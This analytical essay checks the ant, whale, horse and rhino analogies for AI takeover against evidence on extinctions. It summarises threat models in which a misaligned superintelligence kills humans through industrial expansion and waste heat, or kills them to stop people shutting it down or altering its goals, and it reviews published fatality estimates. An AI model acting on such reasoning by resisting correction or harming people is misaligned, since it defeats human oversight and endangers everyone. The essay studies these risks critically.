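People found both cattle and whales useful and killed both in enormous numbers, yet the total weight of the world's cattle has quadrupled since 1850, while that of the great whales has collapsed. Farmers own their cattle and control their breeding, so they have a reason to keep enough alive to sell the next year, whereas a whaler who spared a whale left it for a rival. Cattle also breed fast enough to be worth keeping, unlike the whales in Clark's model.

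Being useful to people can therefore make a species more numerous or nearly destroy it, and the use model alone doesn't predict which. The total weight of livestock grew because farmers wanted meat, milk, wool and labour, and whales declined because whalers wanted oil and meat, so neither change is evidence of goodwill or malice towards the animals.

Harm done through indifference is harder to see in these totals. When farmers clear a forest, fewer wild animals can live there because the land now feeds people and livestock. Some of the growth in domesticated mammals therefore displaced wild ones, even where nobody hunted them. But the totals don't separate animals that were shot from those that starved or were never born, so this share can't be calculated from them.

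Killing animals out of hostility barely changes the total weight of wild mammals, because farmers most often persecute predators, which make up little of it. According to Our World in Data, all the world's wild land carnivores, including lions, bears and wolves, make up about 3% of the weight of wild land mammals. Killing them all would at first reduce the total by only about 600,000 tonnes, and the total might then rise as their prey multiplied. Deer have multiplied in Europe and North America partly because people had killed most of the wolves and lynxes that ate them, and white-tailed deer now weigh more in total than any other wild land mammal species.

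## Testing the claim that humans destroy ants without hating them

Few people hesitate to destroy an anthill, so writers on AI risk often use ants to illustrate how a superintelligence could destroy humanity without hating it. People do mostly destroy ants without hatred. The conclusion about humanity is less certain, because people have wiped out countless colonies, yet ants still live almost everywhere and together weigh more than the world's wild birds and mammals.

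### Versions of the comparison

Hawking's version is the best known. In a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, a reader asked how he would present his views to people who mistook them for a belief in evil machines. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* quotes his reply: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He then described someone who has nothing against ants but runs a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill. The example supports the modest claim that a powerful agent can do great harm without malice. Hawking did not mention the ants living beyond the reservoir or say that the builders might move the nest.

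Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with AI risk, told almost the same story that year in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. He asked the interviewer, David Pogue, whether he would stamp on an ant on the pavement for fun, and Pogue said no. Tegmark then asked him to imagine running a hydroelectric plant and finding an anthill in the flood zone just before turning the water on. The ants die because the manager's goals conflict with theirs and the manager is more powerful. Tegmark didn't say how hard it would be to spare the ants, and a manager who could save them by waiting a day might well do so.

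In both stories the manager knows about the anthill. In Undark's 2017 retelling, *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, the engineers "don't care or even notice". Whether they notice matters because, as with South Asia's vultures, information can save the anthill only if nobody had noticed it.

The philosopher Émile Torres drew a much larger conclusion in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2017), a reply to the science writer Michael Shermer, who had argued that AI could not end humanity. In Torres's example, people bulldoze ant colonies to build suburbs, causing an "ant genocide" without hating the ants. A superintelligence could then cause human extinction "for the very same reason". But the builders destroy only the colonies on one site, and Torres does not explain why the AI's victims would include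 everybody. The article gives reasons to expect a superintelligence to be very powerful, such as its speed and its ability to improve itself, but these do not show how far it would use that power.

The anthill comparison also covers only one of the ways these writers think an AI might kill people. Undark describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI given the task of making paper clips turns everything into paper clips, including people. That fits the use model. The same AI might also get rid of people because they could switch it off, which fits the hostility model.

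### Ants that people kill on purpose, and ants they spare

Tegmark is right that few people stamp on ants for fun, but many poison them. Householders put down ant powder, and farmers in Latin America use poisoned bait against leafcutter ants, which strip their crops. From the late 1950s to the 1970s, the US government spread insecticides from aircraft over millions of hectares of the South to eliminate fire ants, which had arrived from South America, but the ants kept spreading. These campaigns were persecution, so the human treatment of ants also includes precedents for the hostility model. It even includes a few for the use model, because people in Colombia eat toasted leafcutter queens and people in Thailand eat weaver ant larvae and pupae.

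Nobody has counted ant deaths by motive. Ploughing and building probably kill far more ants than poison does because they affect so much land. The claim that people mostly destroy ants without hating them is therefore reasonable.

People sometimes spare ants that are in the way of construction. German law protects red wood ants, which build large mounds in forests, and developers there pay specialists to dig up the nests and move them. Protection varies by country, and *Challenges and a call to action for protecting European red wood ants* reports that some European countries leave ants, or even all insects, out of their national lists of threatened species. Still, the German rule shows that builders can accommodate ants when the law requires it and the cost is small.

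### The number of ants and of extinct ant species

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) estimates that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or 2.5 million for each person. The estimate combines 489 studies from every continent where ants live. For ants on the ground, Schultheiss and colleagues used surveys that had collected all the ants foraging in a measured area of leaf litter. They multiplied the average density in each type of vegetation, such as tropical savanna, by the area it covers, which gave about 3 quadrillion. Adding ants in trees and ants that stay in the nest brought the total to 20 quadrillion, with a standard error of 5 quadrillion.

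The larger figure is less certain than the smaller one because it depends on only 24 studies of tree-living ants and on published estimates of how many ants stay in the nest. It is also probably too low, because Schultheiss and colleagues had no usable data for northern conifer forests or for ants that live entirely underground, and they left out eggs, larvae and queens.

They estimated that all these ants contain 12 million tonnes of carbon, a fifth of the figure for humans. Their live weight is roughly 80 million tonnes, about four times that of all wild land mammals. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) calculated that the insects, mites and similar animals in the world's soil have a dry weight of about 200 million tonnes, and that ants make up about 10% of it. Roughly half of an insect's dry weight is carbon, so this implies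 about 10 million tonnes of carbon in ants, fairly close to the first estimate.

Ants also live in towns, though in smaller numbers, so building on land need not remove every ant from it. Traps in urban parks and gardens caught about a sixth as many ants as traps in savannas, the habitat with the highest catches. This difference does not measure how many ants a given town displaced, because savannas are warm and many of the towns are not.

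A single count can't show whether ants are increasing or declining, and the record of extinct species is hardly more informative. As of October 2026, the Red List included no ant among its extinct species, but assessors have examined very few ants. *Ant systematics*, a review of ant classification, counts about 14,260 valid living species. AntWiki's *IUCN Red List vulnerable species* lists 129 ants rated Vulnerable, less than 1% of that number. According to IUCN (2024), the specialists who assess ants aimed to assess 50 more species between 2021 and 2025. At that rate, they would need more than a thousand years to assess every named living species.

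The ants on the Red List are not typical of ants in general. *Further records of social parasitic ants in Europe* reports that 17 of the 18 Bulgarian ants on the list are social parasites, which depend on the workers of other ant species for at least part of their lives. Many social parasites are rare and have small ranges, so their ratings are a poor guide to how threatened other ants are.

The gap is just as wide for other small land animals. Cox, Westrip and colleagues (2026), in *Global extinction risk assessment of soil-dependent species*, report that assessors have covered 12,484 of an estimated 7 million species of insects, spiders and other land arthropods, or 0.18%. Among the 1,758 threatened soil-dependent species they examined, the most common threats were farming, which affected 1,046 species, and building, which affected 578. This fits the anthill comparison, although more than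 half of the soil species on the Red List are vertebrates such as burrowing lizards and frogs.

The absence of recorded ant extinctions is weak evidence that no ant species have died out. According to *This is the way the world ends*, a study of invertebrate extinctions in Australia, the Red List classes 384 of the 27,363 invertebrates assessed worldwide as extinct, or 1.4%. If ants had died out at that rate, about 200 of the named species would be gone. The true number may be lower, because assessors have concentrated on groups they knew to be in trouble, or higher, because species that die out before anyone names them leave no record. Senckenberg's *Ants Worldwide* cites an estimate that there are two to three times as many ant species as biologists have described.

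### Fiji's declining ants

The best evidence of how people have affected ants over a long period comes from Fiji. In *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated the past population sizes of many ant species from the DNA of museum specimens. The method works because a shrinking population loses its rare gene variants first, while a growing one accumulates new variants. Researchers can therefore use the mix of variants in recent specimens to infer how populations changed long before anyone counted them.

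The team sequenced DNA from more than 4,000 specimens of over a hundred species. Much of the DNA had broken into short fragments, so they needed special methods to compare it. They used the ants' family tree to work out how each group had reached the islands, and identified at least 65 separate arrivals, from natural colonisations millions of years ago to recent introductions through trade. They then fitted population models to see which species' populations had grown and which had shrunk.

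Researchers found that 79% of Fiji's endemic ant species, those that live only there, were in decline. The declines began after people reached the islands about 3,000 years ago and accelerated in the past 300 years, around the time that Europeans brought new species and, later, industrial farming. Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026) lists 88 endemic species, so about 70 would be in decline if the researchers' models covered them all. In contrast, ants native to the wider Pacific have generally increased, as have those that people introduced, Beckwith notes in *Revealed*, a summary for the publisher of the journal *Science*.

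The endemic ants live mostly in intact forest at high elevations, and sensitivity to habitat disturbance was the best predictor of decline. That supports the indifference model, since Fiji's farmers had no reason to care whether an ant in the forest they cleared lived anywhere else. The dates are approximate, though, and in this kind of model a population that has split into isolated groups can look like one that has shrunk. The study also can't detect species that died out before collectors arrived, because there are no specimens of them.

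A Fijian bee species shows a similar pattern. *Genomics Reveal Population Crash and Range Contraction in Elusive Fijian Hylaeus Bees* estimates that the species' breeding population has fallen by about 99% since European colonisation, though the estimate ranges from 82% to 99.9%.

### Insect numbers elsewhere

Studies of insects elsewhere disagree. Caspar Hallmann and colleagues (2017) found one of the steepest declines in German nature reserves, where the weight of flying insects caught in traps fell by 76% over 27 years. In the United States, Collin Edwards and colleagues (2025) combined about 76,000 butterfly surveys and found that butterfly numbers fell by 22% between 2000 and 2020.

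Roel van Klink and colleagues (2020) looked more widely, at 166 long-term surveys covering 1,676 sites. They found that land insects declined by about 9% a decade but freshwater insects increased by about 11%, perhaps because governments had cleaned up rivers. Michael Crossley and colleagues (2020) found no overall decline in more than 5,300 series of counts from American research sites, as gains in some series offset losses in others. Critics objected that changes in how and where people sampled could have hidden real trends in those data.

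Museum specimens also give mixed results. *Museum Genomics of an Important Swedish Pollinator Reveals Population Stability Across Time* found no decline in one pollinator, while *Museum specimens reveal the genomic consequences of long-term population decline* found a decline in another. Assessments of extinction risk have worsened, but partly because assessors know more. Down To Earth's *Conservation status of wild bees, butterflies and other pollinators in Europe dire* reports that 172 of Europe's 1,928 assessed wild bee species are now threatened, up from 77 in 2014, when assessors had too little information to classify more than half of the species.

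Land insects have probably declined in many places, especially where farming is intensive, but not everywhere. The evidence is thinnest where most ground-foraging ants live. Most long-term surveys come from Europe and North America, but Schultheiss and colleagues found that 61% of these ants live in tropical moist forests and tropical savannas.

### Whether the comparison predicts extinction

Flooding an anthill kills a colony but barely changes the total number of ants. Reservoirs cover roughly 0.2% of the world's land. If ants were spread evenly, filling all those reservoirs would have killed about 40 trillion of some 20 quadrillion ants. Even if ants declined by 9% a decade for a hundred years, nearly 8 quadrillion would remain. On this evidence, an AI that treated people as builders treat ants would kill those in its way and leave the rest, which could still mean an enormous number of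 deaths but not extinction.

This objection is flawed because it compares one species, humans, with the whole ant family, which has more than 14,000 species. A fairer test is whether building and farming wipe out individual species, and they do when a species lives only in the area that people convert. The dams on the Coosa River wiped out several snail species this way. Most of Fiji's endemic ant species are also declining toward extinction, although the ones in the study are still alive.

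Habitat loss can wipe out even a very numerous species if it depends on a small area. The Rocky Mountain locust, a grasshopper of the American West, formed swarms of several trillion in the 1870s. The last known live specimens date from 1902. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood argues that between outbreaks the species retreated to a few river valleys, where settlers ploughed and flooded the ground that held its eggs. Nobody studied the valleys at the time, so the evidence is circumstantial. Farmers hated the locust, and some states paid bounties for it, but if Lockwood is right, farmers exterminated it by accident while growing crops.

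Humans live in most parts of the world, so a superintelligence would have to convert far more than one region to end them. If its project covered the whole planet, humans would lose their only habitat, like a snail species whose only shoal lies under a reservoir. Dams and suburbs are not precedents for a project of that size, so the anthill comparison gives no reason to expect one. That reason has to come from an argument about the AI's goals.

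The objection holds only if the AI would stop well short of using the whole planet, because it needed little, because taking more land was not worthwhile, or because something prevented it. The damage would also have to stay local. A reservoir does not change the air over the next valley, but a project that overheated the planet would harm people far from any building site. Survivors would also need enough land to live on, including about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person at present yields. An ant colony can nest under a paving stone, so people might die out after a loss of land that many ants would survive.

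For the reply to hold, the AI would have to take, or make uninhabitable, every place where a lasting human population could live. It would also need a reason to keep going when only a few such places were left, and people would have to be unable to stop it.

### Ants that try to align humans

The ants in Hawking's story had no part in shaping the engineers' goals, whereas people will have built the AI and tried to give it goals that suit them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer accounts for this difference by imagining that ants had somehow been able to align humans, meaning that the humans do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. He describes the results in seven short fictional memoirs by such humans.

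In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never develop science, so they can't help when a disease strikes the colonies. In another, the ants have made humans enjoy killing anteaters, so the humans breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the colonies to hunt. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants before the humans spear them. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them.

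Restricting what the humans may do prevents such schemes but also makes the humans less useful to the ants. If humans may only give the ants information, many ants die because humans cannot explain an infection to them. Many also die if humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, because humans can then lead a sick ant away from the nest but can't use a fungicide.

Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. In the sixth memoir, they treat the anthill as sacred and spread through the galaxy to protect it, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn that other planets exist. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand physics, and decides to send some of them travelling at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question is meaningful, since an ant that could understand physics would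 no longer be much like an ant.

The anteater farms fit the indifference model, because the humans are pursuing a pleasure that the ants gave them and some ants die as a side effect. The deaths from disease fit none of the three models. The humans neither cause these deaths nor gain from them, and would have prevented them if the ants had known what to ask for. Hawking and Tegmark suggest that the ants' problem is that the person in charge has other goals. In Conitzer's version, the ants can choose the humans' goals but still lose their colonies, because they understand too little to choose well.

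Conitzer acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because ants could never have shaped human goals, and because ants and humans both evolved, whereas people design AI. He also assumes an AI as far above humans as humans are above ants. If the gap were smaller, people might, with enough effort and help, follow the AI's explanations and then correct its goals, as ants never could with humans. Conitzer sees no good reason to count on that, but he thinks many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, and that their methods may suit it better.

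## What the causes of extinction suggest about a superintelligence

Flooding a valley for a reservoir kills only the ants that live there, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to kill every human has to explain why it would use the whole planet or deliberately kill the survivors. The best-known writers who expect this base their argument on what they think almost any goal would require, and they use extinct species mainly as illustrations.

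### The planet and the atoms

In the most quoted sentence on the subject, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but that you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else" (*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, 2008). The sentence combines two claims, that the AI is indifferent to people and that it can use their atoms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since separated these claims.

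MIRI's *The Problem* describes an AI that takes air, water, sunlight and even human bodies because it can use them. It also describes machines that build more machines and give off so much waste and heat that Earth becomes uninhabitable within months. A human death from that heat would be a side effect, like the death of a snail in a silted river. Only an AI that takes the bodies themselves for use clearly fits the use model.

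Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, illustrate the danger of heat in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a story about an AI called Sable. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, the story ends with Earth overheating rather than with a coordinated strike. Sable builds fusion plants until Earth is too hot for people but not for factories, and the oceans, used as coolant, boil away.

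Waste heat from an AI's machines could kill everyone even if the machines didn't cover all the land. People now use energy at about one six-thousandth of the rate at which Earth absorbs sunlight. If an AI doubled that use 13 times with fusion power, it would add more heat than the Sun does, and Earth would have to shed more than twice as much heat as it does now. A planet sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero, so even a doubling would raise that temperature by about 19%, or roughly 50 °C at the surface. People would die well before then. This argument is stronger than the anthill argument because the damage would not stay local, but it applies only to an AI that keeps growing on Earth.

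The claim about atoms is much weaker. All living humans together weigh about 400 million tonnes, or roughly one part in 15 trillion of Earth's mass. Burning their bodies would release about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet's surface in half a minute.

Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI would take energy from both the Sun and living things, as long as collecting it from living things yielded more than it used. He roughly estimates, from memory, that burning everything alive on a square metre would yield as much energy as about ten days of the sunlight that falls there. His reasoning holds for an AI that gives people no weight at all, but even a slight reason to keep people alive could outweigh so small a gain.

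Usefulness could also protect people, as it has protected cattle. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. American farms had more than 20 million horses in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. Soares adds that the remaining horses survive because people like them. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to the book, argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI would soon find a substitute for them too. The horse is a good precedent for humans losing their jobs, but this makes it a poor precedent for their extinction, because affection and sport were enough to keep millions of horses alive.

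### Killing humans as a threat

An AI might also kill people because they could threaten it. Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another that might rival it. MIRI adds that people might try to shut the AI down or change its goals, and either would stop it from achieving the goals it has. The AI would not need to hate people or have an instinct for self-preservation. MIRI compares it to Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because captures help it win.

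Killing humans because they are a threat resembles persecution more than habitat loss. A farmer who clears a forest has what he wants once the land is bare and doesn't follow the monkeys that got away, whereas one who shoots predators gains from each death, so any survivors remain targets. The threat argument therefore gives a superintelligence a reason to pursue the last humans, a reason that is missing from the anthill comparison.

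People who persecute a species often stop before wiping it out, though, because the few survivors do little harm. The last few wolves, for example, kill few sheep. People usually continue to the last individual only when a handful of survivors could restore the problem. Conservationists who clear rats from an island try to kill every one, since a single pregnant female can start a new population. Health workers pursued smallpox until the last natural case, in 1977. Under Soares's argument, humans are also a problem that a few survivors could restore.

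They probably don't belong there. A few surviving people could not build a superintelligence without chip factories, data centres and a lot of electricity, and an AI could destroy those and leave the people alive. It could also watch the people. A commenter under Soares's post argued that several superintelligent guards for each person would need little more energy than a human body uses. Soares thinks killing clever opponents would be easier than building surveillance they could never get around.

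The strength of each argument depends on how much more powerful the AI is than humanity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in reply to Soares that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. He thinks the danger from humans would hardly matter to a very powerful one. So the threat argument is most convincing for an AI that can only just defeat humanity, while the heat argument applies only to one that already controls enormous industries. Both arguments could apply to the same AI at different stages.

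Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that mass killing would usually help even a weaker AI. In the discussion of his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI which killed many people early would risk a stronger response. Other commenters objected that an AI, unlike a coup leader, would not need people to rule over, and that killing people with an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Their argument seems stronger than his once robots can run the power stations. Until then, an AI that killed its human workforce would probably lose its own power supply.

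### The cost of sparing humans

Christiano's main objection to Soares was that Soares had not estimated how much an AI would gain by killing humans. Christiano guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner, because keeping Earth livable might delay the AI by something like a month.

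A month matters so little because most of the resources in question are in other galaxies. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the universe's expansion carries about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, so a month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion of them out of reach. Feeding people would take an even smaller share of the resources. Eight billion human bodies together run on about 0.8 trillion watts, roughly one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output.

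If sparing people takes so few of an AI's resources, a very slight preference for doing so would be enough. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more on preserving nature or on respecting gods they don't believe in. He also thinks an AI's preferences are likely to be messy, as human ones are, and finds it implausible to be confident that they would include no concern for the civilisation that built it.

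Christiano still gave about even odds that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. But he considered three other explanations more likely than an AI that didn't care and killed people for resources:

- AIs at war with each other might have to expand quickly or seize what people have.
- A weak AI might kill people in order to take over.
- An AI might want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth into a data centre, or might simply dislike people.

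The war between AIs closely resembles whaling, where no fleet gained by sparing a whale. The AIs together would lose almost nothing if they all waited a few days, but an AI that paused to protect people could lose its whole share to one that did not. Soares does not expect long fights of this kind, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. He also replied that his post was meant only to show that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them, which is a narrower purpose than Christiano supposed.

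The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely an AI is to care a little about humans, and what that would achieve. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to the 2025 book, gives the strongest case that it would achieve little. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with each other. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly edit humans to suit its other tastes. It might also count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals.

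Conservation partly supports them. People who restore islands poison thousands of rats to protect a few hundred birds, so they preserve the version of nature they prefer. But they do preserve the birds, mostly without altering them.

Another objection is that an AI could care slightly about humans and still give up nothing to keep them alive. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that valued humanity slightly less than one extra galaxy would take the galaxy, even if it already had a billion. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large they are. He argued that even people who try to do the most good overall would not kill everyone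 on Earth to gain a galaxy. That is probably true of people, but it doesn't show that an AI would have that kind of concern.

Even a cheap rescue may not happen. In the vaquita's case, the fishing crews who bore the cost kept using gillnets. Greenblatt accepts that human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. He thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might do better, which is plausible for a single AI but less so for rival AIs in a race.

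### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt tries to combine these considerations. He estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be around 25%. He calls the piece low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He counts it as death when people's minds are copied into a computer against their will and the originals are destroyed, unless they would accept this on reflection.

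His three causes of death correspond fairly well to the three models.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including by extinction | 15% | Indifference, with some use |
| Taking and keeping power | About 25% of people on average, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5% | Hostility |
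| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths, including by extinction | 4% | Hostility or use |

Greenblatt puts the risk from industrial expansion at about 25%. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small reason to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small reason isn't enough. An impatient AI, for example, might refuse to wait even a month, just as a whale owner with a high discount rate might refuse to let whales breed. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that people are safe from the expansion. He raises this to about 75% because some AIs may have a stronger reason to protect people or no wish to expand.

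The result depends almost entirely on the 85% figure, which Greenblatt reaches partly by assuming that others might offer the AI something in return for sparing people. They could be aliens it meets later, or agents it can never contact but whose behaviour it can predict (acausal trade). One reader put the chance that an AI would have any such reason at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 15% in the same calculation gives a risk of at least 85% that the expansion kills most people.

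Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In the discussion, he gave about a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He raised the risk of most people dying in the expansion to about 35%, and the risk of the expansion causing something like extinction to about 25%. He had earlier put the overall chance of extinction after a takeover at one in three, under Soares's post, and then lowered it. These revisions show how weakly supported the estimates are.

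MIRI's research leaders are far more pessimistic and put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon. That figure is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25%, because it accounts for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence or that a takeover fails. It implies less than a 10% chance that an AI takes over and spares people.

Greenblatt's figures also show why deaths and extinction need separate estimates. An AI's efforts to take and keep power account for about a fifth of the extinction risk he estimates but perhaps two-fifths of the expected deaths, because an AI could kill billions to win a conflict and have no reason to continue killing afterward.

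### Examples that AI writers take from extinction

Max Tegmark often uses the black rhino as an example. In a 2025 interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he describes a rhino that can't understand how weaker two-legged animals drove it to extinction. The published text reads "North American black rhino", presumably a mistake for the West African black rhino, a subspecies that IUCN declared extinct in 2011.

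The example supports Tegmark's point that intelligence can defeat strength. Poachers killed the West African black rhino for its horn, which buyers wanted for traditional medicine and dagger handles, so the case fits the use model rather than the indifference model. Use alone doesn't fully explain the killing, though, because rhino horn grows back, and rangers in southern Africa cut it off living animals to deter poachers. Poachers could in principle do the same, but they kill the rhino because that is quicker and safer, and they value their convenience more than its life.

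Orangutans are a better example of habitat loss, though not a pure one. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares humanity's position with that of orangutans, whose forest people clear for other purposes without wishing them harm. However, Maria Voigt and colleagues (2018) estimated that Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, most of them from areas that were still forested, and concluded that hunting and other killing must have played a large part. Villagers kill orangutans for food, out of fear and to protect crops, so the species provides evidence for all three models.

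Tegmark has also exaggerated the scale of past extinctions. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Expert says that AI could wipe out the human race* (2023) quotes him telling Swedish television that humans have exterminated about half of all other species. The Red List records fewer than 1% of its assessed species as extinct, and adding even a generous estimate of unrecorded extinctions would not bring the total near half. The claim is close to true only for large land mammals over the past 129,000 years, and researchers still dispute how many of those extinctions people caused.

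The closest precedent for the removal of a rival may be the extinction of other human species. Our species is the last of perhaps a dozen human-like species that lived in the past several million years, according to a comment on the forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*. Tegmark attributes the Neanderthals' extinction to our greater intelligence. But nobody knows how much violence was involved. Neanderthals were few and scattered, the climate was unstable, and they had children with modern humans, whose descendants outside Africa still carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA.

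### From shares of causes to probabilities

Even a correct list of examples would not show how a superintelligence would behave. The ranking of motives depends on what we count. Counting individual animals instead of species, for instance, makes fishing far more important, because crews catch 1–2 trillion wild fish a year, according to Alison Mood and Phil Brooke.

| What is counted | Leading cause | Model it favours |
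|---|---|---|
| Species extinct since 1500, in the best-studied groups | Invasive species, in 57% of cases | Indifference |
| The same species plus 271 mammals lost earlier | Uncertain: hunting and other resource use in perhaps 36–60% | Indifference or use |
| 3,129 vertebrate populations | Exploitation (31%), just ahead of habitat loss (27%) | Use, narrowly |
| Wild vertebrates that people kill each year | Probably fishing | Use |
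| Weight of wild mammals lost since 1850 | Mainly whaling | Use |

Including insects would shift the count of individuals again, this time towards indifference or persecution, because ploughing and insecticides probably kill more insects than crews catch fish. However, nobody has counted the insects killed.

Humans are one species, so species are the natural unit for judging whether everyone would die, while individuals are a better unit for estimating how many people would die. Total weight has no obvious bearing on either question.

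No choice of unit turns a share into a forecast, though. The record shows how often a motive was present among species that died out. By Bayes' rule, that share depends on two other quantities:

P(motive | extinction) = P(motive) × P(extinction | motive) / P(extinction)

P(motive) is how often people treat a species in a given way, and P(extinction | motive) is how often a species treated that way dies out. Suppose farmers clear land where 1,000 species live, wiping out ten of them, and persecute another 20 species, wiping out five. Land clearance then causes two-thirds of the 15 extinctions, but only 1% of the species that lost land died out, compared with 25% of those the farmers persecuted. If a superintelligence were equally likely to treat humans in either way, and humans were as vulnerable as these species, then if humans died out, there would be about a 96% chance that persecution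 was the cause.

The same record can thus make land clearance look like the main danger or a minor one, depending on what the AI is likely to want, which we can't learn from extinct species. People killed a large share of the animals for food, but an AI does not eat meat, so this is no reason to expect it to kill humans for their bodies.

The overall chance of extinction is just as hard to estimate from the record. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects comparison groups for such estimates because some forecasters consider them the best starting point, but accepts that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The上 estimate depends heavily on which group is chosen. Under 1% of all species on the Red List are recorded as extinct, compared with 52% of large land mammals, and humans belong to both groups. All of these losses also involve one powerful species,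 humans, so hundreds of extinctions are closer to one observation of what a more capable agent does than to hundreds of independent ones. MIRI's writers use horses and crabgrass as illustrations, but MIRI also warns against relying too much on analogies.

The extinction record may understate the risk from a superintelligence. People need breathable air, fresh water and moderate temperatures, so they have had a strong reason to keep the planet habitable for themselves, which has also kept it habitable for many other animals. A superintelligence running on machines would not share that need. But the record may also overstate the risk, because no extinct animal could negotiate with people or help decide what people wanted.
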